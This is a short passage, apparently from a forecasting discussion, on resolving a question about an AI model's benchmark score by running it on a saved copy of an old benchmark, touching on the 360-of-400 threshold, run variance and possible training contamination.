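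If a saved copy of the old benchmark turned up, the resolver could run the model on it instead of converting the successor's score. The conversion suggests that the model would score about 91%, so the question could still resolve either way. If the old version also has 400 tasks, the model would need to solve 360. The sampling error in the successor's score would no longer matter, because the question is about the score on those particular tasks. The model's answers could still vary between runs, and the resolver would have to check whether the model had trained on the old tasks, especially if they had been public for years.
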